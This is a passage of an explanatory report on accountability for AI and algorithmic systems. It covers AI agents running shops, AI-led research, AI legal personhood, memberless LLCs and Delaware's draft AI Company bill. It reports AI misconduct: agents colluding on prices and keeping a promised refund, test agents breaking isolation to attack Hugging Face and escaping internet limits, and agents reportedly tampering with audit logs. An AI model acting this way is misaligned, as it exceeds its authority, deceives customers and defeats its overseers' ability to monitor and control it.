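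Citizens need to be able to understand the software in practice, not just in principle. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult its residents before it changes a law, and invites them all to a meeting they can reach only by helicopter. Publishing an algorithm that takes years of training to understand is similar, and poor people, whom such systems often target, can least afford the training. Most other voters have little reason to learn, because one vote rarely changes anything and they don't expect the software to affect them.

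One proposed remedy is a counterfactual explanation, such as "if you earned twice as much, you would have received the loan". A person can understand this without knowing how the model works. Chomanski objects that the person would need technical knowledge to check whether the explanation is accurate. That requirement seems too strict if a court or an independent auditor can do the checking, though the person then has to trust them.

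Chomanski nevertheless defends algorithmic government. He imagines Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence carefully and states her true reasons. A realistic one is harsher when hungry, has biases and wants to please the nobles. Chomanski then gives the realistic queen an adviser who never explains her opinions. Trustworthy auditors find that Oona is more accurate with the adviser than alone, and that the adviser would be more accurate still if she decided without Oona. Chomanski argues that people should welcome the adviser, and should also accept it if Oona defers to the adviser whenever they disagree, because they would accept an experienced Oona who had become equally accurate through an instinct she could not put into words.

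He adds that human decisions are less transparent than they seem. In one study he cites, judges setting bail mentioned many considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation. So a fair comparison is between opaque software and officials whose stated reasons may be wrong. Since voters already understand little of how government decides, he suggests they may have little to lose from algorithms and should look at the results.

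The defence is persuasive where someone can measure the results. Oona's story depends heavily on the auditors, because without them nobody would know that the adviser was accurate. Governments have often lacked such auditors, as the MiDAS case showed. Accuracy has no clear meaning when people disagree about the goal, such as how much to spend on housing. Chomanski also assumes that greater accuracy does not come with more bias, an assumption an agency would have to test.

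A judge's stated reasons can be useful even when they are not the real ones. An appeal court can reject a bad reason and order a new decision, while a score without reasons gives the defendant's lawyer much less to challenge.

### Three different losses

Critics of automated government often treat three separate complaints as one: that nobody can explain a decision, that nobody can be blamed for it, and that nobody can be voted out over it. Any of these can occur alone. If a minister installs an unexplainable model despite clear warnings, nobody can explain a particular refusal, but she is to blame and voters can remove her government. If engineers trace an error to a fault that no reasonable test would have found, they can explain it fully, but nobody is to blame. In most countries, citizens cannot vote out a judge, but the judge still has to give reasons.

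| What citizens lack | Would better explanations restore it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Yes, if someone can check that they are true | Access to the data and help for people who cannot afford an expert |
| Someone to blame | Partly | Records of who knew about a problem and who could have stopped it |
| Someone to vote out | No | An elected person with the power to change or withdraw the system |

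Better explanations can reveal that someone was at fault, for instance by showing that a manager set the cut-off score to meet a savings target. They can also make it fair to hold people responsible in future. An official who knows what drives a score has the knowledge that Matthias requires, although she also needs the time and authority to reject the score. If everyone took reasonable care, an explanation will only confirm that nobody was at fault.

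Voting works through what Bovens describes as a chain of delegation. Voters give power to representatives, who give it to ministers, who give it to civil servants, and each answers to the one before. Software does not break this chain as long as a minister can change the software and has to answer for it. Explanations of the software's decisions help voters judge the minister, but elections are a poor remedy for harm to a small group, because most voters are unaffected and have many other issues to consider. Such groups depend more on courts, auditors and ombudsmen.

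The chain of accountability breaks if the department can no longer work without the software, because voters could replace the minister and the department would still send the same letters.

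## How much do AI agents already run without people?

Software was making decisions faster than people could stop them long before anyone built an AI agent, most visibly in financial markets. Two failures in the United States, in 2010 and 2012, show how much a trading program can do before anyone steps in. Both programs followed fixed rules and were not AI agents.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

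On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because investors worried about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked an index of large American companies. Prices then collapsed and recovered within half an hour. Staff at the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the episode and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

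The fund had chosen a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The fund had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 in an earlier sale of similar size, when it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

High trading volume normally suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but here high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells very quickly, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In about 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling made the program sell faster. For example, if 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next, but if reselling raises the volume to 60,000, it sells 5,400,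 even though there are no new buyers. The contract's price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

The fall in the futures market ended when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Trading in individual shares was more disrupted, because many firms' systems had also stopped automatically and staff needed time to work out what was happening. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

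In 2012 Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so on 1 August the server kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

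People had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw an unusually large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits and could not stop the orders. While trading continued, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers repeat the fault.

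Knight's staff had full authority to disconnect the system and every reason to stop the trading. For 45 minutes they could not stop it, because they did not know what was wrong and had no procedure for when to disconnect. They had nominal but not effective control of the system. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and fined Knight $12 million.

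After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic five-minute pauses for shares whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. People can control a very fast system by deciding in advance when it must stop. Such limits are harder to write for an AI agent that can send messages, negotiate and choose its own suppliers, because its designers have to anticipate many more kinds of mistake.

### An AI shopkeeper

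In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes roughly the first month, when the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. Its instructions called it the "owner" of the vending machine and told it to make a profit, but legally it owned nothing.

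Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send messages to anyone outside the experiment.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For two days it also wrote messages as if it were human, including a promise to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie.

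Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the second phase (December 2025) describes much better results. Newer models ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Among the most useful changes were instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses largely disappeared, but the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

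Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up an item's full price. The executive agent refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so Anthropic suspects that the shop improved despite the new agent. Companies that hope to replace human supervisors with AI ones risk the same problem, since a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the worker will not catch them.

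The agents could not pay suppliers directly, so a human checked every purchase. Employees also delivered goods, filled shelves and stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at less than California's minimum wage. After an employee made an unsupported claim about votes, Claudius also announced that another employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to reverse the appointment.

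Most of these customers worked for the company that made the model, and many enjoyed trying to trick it. Ordinary customers might have caused less trouble, but fraudsters would have been more hostile. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agents in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the business there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

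### Profits in a simulation

Andon Labs also has a benchmark called Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers for a simulated year. It has to cope with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. No one helps the agent during a run, but the goods and customers aren't real.

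Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, so the best of these agents earned roughly an eighth of that.

In a later test, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because competitors affect how much each machine can earn. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

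A high balance can also reflect bad conduct. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar mattered. The shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, by contrast, gave too much away. An owner who looked only at the accounts would prefer the agent that cheated, at least until a customer complained or a competition authority investigated.

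### Manfred's company in Ohio

In May 2026 a firm called ClawBank claimed that its agent, Manfred, had formed an LLC in Ohio by itself. Software that can fill in a form and make a payment could easily complete the paperwork. Ohio requires the company's name, a fee, and the name and address of a "statutory agent", a person or company in the state that accepts legal documents for the new company.

ClawBank's claim deserves caution because the firm benefits from publicity about what its product can do. Even if Manfred completed every form, someone may have told it to start a company, given it the money and agreed to receive the legal documents. The federal tax authority also requires a new company to name a human "responsible party" before it issues a tax number.

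Filing the form also does not make Manfred the owner. Ohio's form does not list an LLC's members, so the public record would not show who they are. The company's internal agreement determines who the members are, and whether an AI system could legally be one is a separate question. If ClawBank or one of its founders is the member, Manfred did the work of a clerk or a lawyer, and a person owns the company.

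### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies have gone further in handing over work inside their own laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A model might overrate or underrate its own part, and an outsider would need to check a sample of the ratings to find out. Even if the ratings are accurate, a research director could let agents design and run a quarter of the experiments and still choose every goal, budget and release date. Under the definition of a self-governing system, those choices matter more than the number of experiments.

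OpenAI made a similar distinction the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. An agent that needs such help may still save a researcher most of a day, but she has to be available to step in.

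Outside researchers have found limits too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished work for a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that agents can carry out experiments but can't yet reliably judge whether the experiments answer the question.

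### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, agents from more than one laboratory acted outside their authority on real computer systems. In the largest known case, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

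METR's best explanation is that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. METR did not describe an attempt to gain money or independence. People had set the task, but the agents ignored the limits on how they could carry it out. For a few days, they governed themselves in a narrow sense, while pursuing a goal that came from the test.

Like Knight's staff, the people in charge had the authority to stop the software but did not know in time what it was doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

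OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are good evidence that the companies could still switch their agents off. The companies also had strong reasons to pause, including the risk of lawsuits and new regulation. A pause would cost a company much more if its customers depended on the agents every hour.

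The pause did not fix the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India (2026), an agent in an OpenAI training run again got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would suspend most other work in which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved a model planned for release in October. Reuters (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

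## Can an AI system own property or a company under present law?

No country appears to treat an AI system as an owner in its own right. Bayern (2016) wrote in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that such systems "are not legal persons under current law". Brensing (2026) wrote in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that they still had no property rights, although he would like the law to give them a limited form of personhood. Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen was mainly publicity.

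Legislatures could change this. In 2017 New Zealand made a river a legal person, with human guardians to act for it. Some legal scholars think existing company law already allows nearly the same result for AI, because a founder can bind a company to do whatever a program decides.

### Electronic persons and artificial inventors

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a special legal status for robots. Under this status, the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". An EU advisory body, the European Economic and Social Committee, objected that makers would take less care if the robot were liable instead of them. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act,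 adopted in 2024, puts its duties on the people and organisations that make, sell or use AI.

Courts have come closest to the question in disputes over patents. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Brensing lists refusals in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Europe and Switzerland, all on the ground that only a human being can be an inventor. An Australian judge initially sided with Thaler, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office does not examine applications in depth.

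These rulings have little bearing on ownership, because a patent's inventor is often not its owner. An engineer may invent a pump, for example, while her employer owns the patent. Thaler wanted the patents for himself, as the owner of DABUS, so the courts did not have to decide whether an AI system could own one.

### A company without members

Bayern first described his memberless company in 2014. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

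1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives the LLC an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which the company must act as a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws and leaves the company without members.

Suppose the software then has the company buy a house for $350,000. The company owns the house, but the software chose it, agreed to the price and will decide when to sell. Under the agreement, no person has the right to overrule the software. After the third step, the company also owns the software that directs it. This might be about as close as present law comes to a self-owning AI system.

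Bayern claims only a limited legal personhood for this arrangement, in which the software could in effect own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. He does not extend the claim to constitutional rights. The software need not be intelligent and could be a simple program that buys and resells online storage. It would need some way to respond to lawsuits, because a court may rule against a company that never answers a claim. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend the company. Regulators could still impose rules on the company, and the state could seek to dissolve it.

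The first and third steps are routine. A critic might object that the second step's promise to obey whatever a program produces is too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary. The main legal dispute is over the fourth step.

### The 90-day rule

Many American states base their LLC law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law under which a company dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* sets the period as "90 consecutive days during which the limited liability company has no members", and Florida Statutes' *Florida Revised Limited Liability Company Act* (2023) uses almost identical wording. If a company's only member withdraws on 1 March and nobody replaces her, the company dissolves around the end of May. In both states,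 people who hold rights to most of the company's payouts can prevent this by agreeing to admit a new member within the 90 days.

Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override the 90-day rule. The model law lists the rules that an agreement may not change. The list includes dissolution by a court but not the 90-day rule, which the official comment treats as a default that applies only if the agreement does not provide otherwise. On this reading, a founder could replace 90 days with 90 years. The argument is fairly strong for the model law, but a state can change the list when it adopts the law, so a founder would have to check her state's statute.

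An LLC without members is harder to sustain in Delaware, where many American companies register. Under the state's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC dissolves if "at any time there are no members", with two exceptions. The first applies if the last member's personal representative, such as the executor of a will, agrees to continue the company and to join it or nominate someone who will. The second applies if the operating agreement provides for a new member to join after the last one has gone, and someone does. The operating agreement can change the usual 90-day deadline, but both exceptions require a new member.

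An operating agreement that let the company exist without members would satisfy neither exception. The section sets no limit on the deadline, so a founder could try 200 years. But until someone joined, nobody could be sure whether the company had already dissolved, and banks and suppliers might refuse to deal with it.

A dissolved company continues to exist while somebody pays its debts, sells its property and closes its affairs. Bayern points out that this can take years, and that software could direct the process. That helps his argument only a little, because a company that has to close its affairs is poorly suited to running a lasting business.

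### Companies that own each other

Bayern offers a variant that avoids the 90-day rule. The founder creates two LLCs and binds both to follow the software. She makes each a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company always has a member, so the 90-day period never begins. The variant also seems to fit Delaware's wording better than a company with no members does.

Corporate law restricts this kind of cross-ownership. Delaware, for example, bars a corporation from voting its own shares through another corporation it controls, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. According to Bayern, LLC statutes typically contain no such ban. Neither A nor B would have to vote anyway, since the software stays in charge unless someone changes the agreements.

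A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. In one of Bayern's examples, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. She then pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything, so no proposal can get more than 980 votes. Four supporters of the project could achieve much the same by requiring a unanimous vote to interfere with the software, since any one of them could then block the other three. Leaving only one ordinary member would be riskier, because that person could usually rewrite the agreement and take the money.

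Only one state would have to accept any of these arrangements, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. A company formed in a permissive state could therefore do business in stricter ones. *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* (Burri, 2016) summarises joint work by Burri, Bayern and others on variants under English, German and Swiss law.

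### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, the main critic of Bayern's reading of the statutes, rejects the memberless company in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argues that a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". He also cites the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as evidence against Bayern's reading.

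Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies for decades, regardless of the pronouns in the statutes. The New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Business lawyers call these "shelf" companies because their creators keep them in reserve until someone needs one.

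Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his examples also show why a court might hesitate. A shelf company has no members because nobody has started to use it, and a grace period gives a business time to replace a member who has died or left. Neither reason applies to a company designed to run without members permanently. A judge who gives weight to the statute's purpose could therefore reject Bayern's device without endangering ordinary shelf companies.

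How courts treat such companies may depend largely on which case reaches them first. Bayern expects the question to arise long after the founder has left. In his example, neighbours discover after eight months that software controls the company that owns the house next door, now worth $390,000, and they sue. It is hard to say which of their rights the company has violated, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. An online service might have completed millions of transactions before anyone sued, and a court would be reluctant to undo them.

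Bayern's examples are mostly harmless, however. A judge would have a much stronger reason to find fault with the fourth step if the company had lost thousands of people's savings and had no owner to pursue. Bayern thinks courts and legislatures should respond to such harm directly instead of objecting to the company's structure.

Scherer disputes that an LLC can lawfully last without members, but he seems to accept that software could control an LLC in practice. Bayern quotes him as seeing no provision that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

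### LoPucki's warning and a more hopeful view

Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, accepted that Bayern's method would work and was alarmed by it. Bayern quotes his warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the method's premises. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, because the state cannot imprison a program. A company would also give the software a legal identity to hide behind. If one state banned such companies, they could move to another, and states that compete for registration fees would have little reason to turn them away.

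LoPucki's prediction about crime is untested. Human criminals can already use shell companies, and few would want to give up the profits to a program. His worry about secrecy has firmer support, because operating agreements are usually private and Bayern himself notes that a founder could name a false member.

Governments have tried to reduce that secrecy for other reasons, such as fighting money laundering. The Corporate Transparency Act, which the United States passed in 2021, required many companies to report the people who own or control them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the kind Bayern's method would use. Brensing mentions similar disclosure rules in the EU but adds that no jurisdiction has passed a law aimed specifically at the formation of companies controlled by algorithms.

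Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, who founded the AI company Norm Ai, argued in *Science* in 2023 that putting AI agents inside a legal form could reduce bad behaviour, partly because injured people would have something to sue. Their article was called "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", where "interspecific law" means a legal system that humans share with another kind of actor.

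The article also claimed that several states have no clear legal ban on companies run entirely by AI agents, with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat this claim in the magazine *Fortune*. It is weaker than claiming that the law allows this, because a court could still decide that the law forbids it. It also concerns running a company, not owning one. Nay has a professional interest in the answer, because Norm Ai is working with Delaware on its proposal for AI-run companies.

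### Has anyone tried it?

In 2019 Bayern described software-controlled companies without members as something courts had yet to see. No published ruling appears to have tested one since. The lack of rulings is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to set one up, because a founder can keep the operating agreement private and has little reason to advertise a structure that a court might dissolve.

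JBizNews reports a claim about who formed Manfred's Ohio company, Aineko LLC, not about who owns it. The financial firm Meow sells a service that forms a separate LLC for each of a customer's AI agents. According to Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, the customer must name a beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately benefits from the company, and verify that person's identity. The customer's own company is the parent of the agent's LLC. This arrangement limits how much a faulty agent can cost the customer but leaves ownership with people.

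Brensing advocates AI personhood, but his first trial would keep human owners. In this pilot, which is still under development, AI systems would work through limited companies in the EU, and holding companies under human control would own those companies.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, and legislators in others have tried to. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed a bill to make clear that AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights. It passed the House in 2026 but stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026) reports.

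| State | Measure denying AI personhood | Last known step | Does it also bar AI from owning property or managing a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | Became law in 2022 | No |
| Utah | House Bill 249 | Became law in 2024 | No |
| Missouri | AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Introduced in 2025 | Yes, both |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Introduced in 2025 | Yes, both |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 | Passed the House in 2026, then stalled | HPPR mentions neither |
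| Kentucky | Request for a bill | Made for the 2027 session | Too early to tell |

The laws in Idaho and Utah would not clearly stop Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the software needs no personhood of its own. A ban on AI owning property would not clearly stop it either, because the company holds the title. A ban on AI managing a company comes closer to stopping it, although a founder could argue that the software is not a manager and that the company is only carrying out its operating agreement.

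To close the gap, a legislature could require every LLC to have a human somewhere in its chain of owners. That would rule out both memberless LLCs and pairs of LLCs that own each other. But such companies formed in other states might still do business in that state unless the legislature also refused to recognise them.

According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the member who owns an Artificial Intelligence Company under Delaware's draft could be a human being or another company. If it can be a company, the final law would have to address who owns that company to ensure that a person ultimately owns the business.

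## Who would pay for harm done by a company run by an AI agent?

If a company harms someone and cannot pay for all the damage, the person harmed normally bears the rest of the loss. That already happens with companies run by people, but a reckless human manager may lose her job, her savings or her freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so more depends on how much money the company holds and whether its owner has to add to it.

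### How Delaware's AIC would work

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a temporary programme for testing it. Officials call the programme a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state eases some of its rules. Delaware News (2025) announced the sandbox initiative a year earlier.

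An AIC has exactly one member, which can be a person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. During the trial only organisations may apply, so a person who wants an AIC would first have to set up an organisation, such as an LLC, to own it. The member chooses an AI agent as manager. The draft defines the agent as one that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent can sign contracts and buy property for the company, but only the member can sue in the company's name. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

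An AIC could carry on any lawful business except banking. A committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's Secretary of State, Attorney General and Chief Justice, would decide who may take part in the sandbox. Applicants would have to swear that they can terminate the agent. The committee could exempt them from particular state rules if the agency in charge of each rule agreed, and nobody could appeal its decisions to a court. The sandbox would run for 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law.

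An AIC in the sandbox may trade only with other organisations, so Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that an AI agent called Luna has managed since April 2026, could not serve its shoppers as an AIC. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes how Luna sets prices and hires staff. An AIC must tell each business partner who its member is, that the state does not endorse it and when the test will end. A cautious partner could then ask the member for a guarantee before signing. People who never deal with the AIC cannot protect themselves this way. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer of the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026.

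Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. If an agent sold a machine with a dangerous fault and had a report of the fault in its files, the buyer would not need to show that the agent had "thought about" the report. It is less clear how broadly a court would interpret "can derive", because a model trained on much of the internet can derive a great deal. These presumptions make it easier to win a case against the AIC, but they do not extend to its member.

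The agent must document everything it does in a signed record, and the member must keep the records for at least two years after the trial. State Representative Krista Griffith told reporters that an attorney would review these logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), but the June draft does not require such a review. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) says that AI agents have reportedly tampered with audit logs. An agent that can alter its own records can mislead whoever reads them. Outsiders would have little chance to notice, because the draft exempts records that regulators collect from Delaware's freedom of information law.

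### When the member would have to pay

The member must first put enough cash or similar assets into the AIC to make it "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have sufficient capital for its kind of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

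In return, the member gets limited liability. Courts sometimes set limited liability aside for ordinary companies and make the owner pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Barnard and Oh (2026), in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, write that this remedy "lacks coherence and consistency". The draft partly replaces it with a test of capital. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it caused the harm, nobody can make the member pay merely because the AIC was the member's instrument or legal agent.

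The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member also remains liable under other laws for its own conduct, so an AI developer that owned an AIC and supplied it with a carelessly tested model could probably still face a claim as the model's developer.

The clauses on capital and liability are hard to reconcile. Suppose the minimum capital is $500,000, and an AIC with $1 million in cash and no debts causes $10 million of harm. It was adequately capitalised before the harm, but is not once it owes the $10 million. The member must add whatever is necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Taken alone, this duty would require the member to add more than $9.5 million, so limited liability would give it very little protection.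 But another clause frees the member from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". If that clause prevails, the victims would share at most $1 million.

The draft does not settle which clause prevails. Its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for joining the sandbox, which suggests that he did not intend the member's liability to be unlimited. A judge who wanted to compensate the victims could still rely on the duty to add capital. Jenkins (2026) mentions in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, on the Business Law Prof Blog, has questioned whether an AIC would protect its owners as intended.

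| What happened | Who would pay under the June draft |
|---|---|
| The AIC has enough money to cover the harm | The AIC |
| The AIC met the capital test at the time but cannot cover the harm | The AIC as far as its money goes; the member's duty to add more is unclear |
| The AIC failed the capital test at the time | The AIC, and possibly the member, who owes it the missing capital and loses part of the shield |
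| The member used the AIC for fraud | The AIC and the member |

A duty to add capital also does little to help victims if the member is itself a company with little money. Applicants must prove that they have adequate capital when they apply, but the draft does not clearly require them to keep it. The AIC may buy insurance but does not have to. It must also reimburse the member for most costs of being sued as its member, so money that could compensate victims may first go to the member's lawyers.

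### Claims against a company that has closed

The member can dissolve an AIC at any time. The company then has to collect its assets and pay its debts before the member receives what is left. A creditor can also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, to dissolve an AIC that lacks adequate capital. A creditor who acts before the money runs out may recover something.

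Victims of an AIC that has closed would have to meet deadlines. The company may write to people it knows have claims and give them at least 120 days to respond. If it rejects a claim, the claimant has 90 days to sue. For everyone else, a single notice in a Delaware newspaper can start a three-year limit on claims. If an AIC's software exposed a hospital's files and the hospital discovered this four years after the notice, its claim would be too late.

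A claimant who sues in time can reach whatever the AIC still holds and whatever the member received after the dissolution, but not profits the member properly took out earlier. If an AIC earned $5 million over two years and paid out $4 million, a victim who sued after it closed could normally reach only the remaining $1 million. The court can order the company to set money aside for claims it has reason to expect, but that does not help with harm nobody has foreseen.

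### A chain of owners without a human

An AIC may not be the member of another AIC. This prevents the simplest chain of AI-run companies, but the draft has no rule about who owns an LLC that serves as the member. A founder could set up two LLCs that own each other, as in Bayern's variant of the memberless company, and make one of them the member of an AIC.

The ban on AICs as members is also easy to avoid. Suppose a founder's company, LLC Y, is the member of AIC 1. AIC 1 buys LLC X, which becomes the member of AIC 2. The founder then gives LLC Y to AIC 2. Each AIC now has an ordinary Delaware LLC as its member, as the draft requires, but the owners form a circle that includes no human.

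The sandbox would make this difficult. Applicants must disclose information about their key staff, and the committee can refuse anyone. Each AIC needs a human "member representative", though this could be a hired professional with no stake in the business. But the founder could wait for approval and then give LLC Y away, since the public filing names the LLC but not its owners. If officials found out, they could shut the AIC down as contrary to public policy. A permanent law without the committee would have to close this gap explicitly.

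### The dispute over the draft

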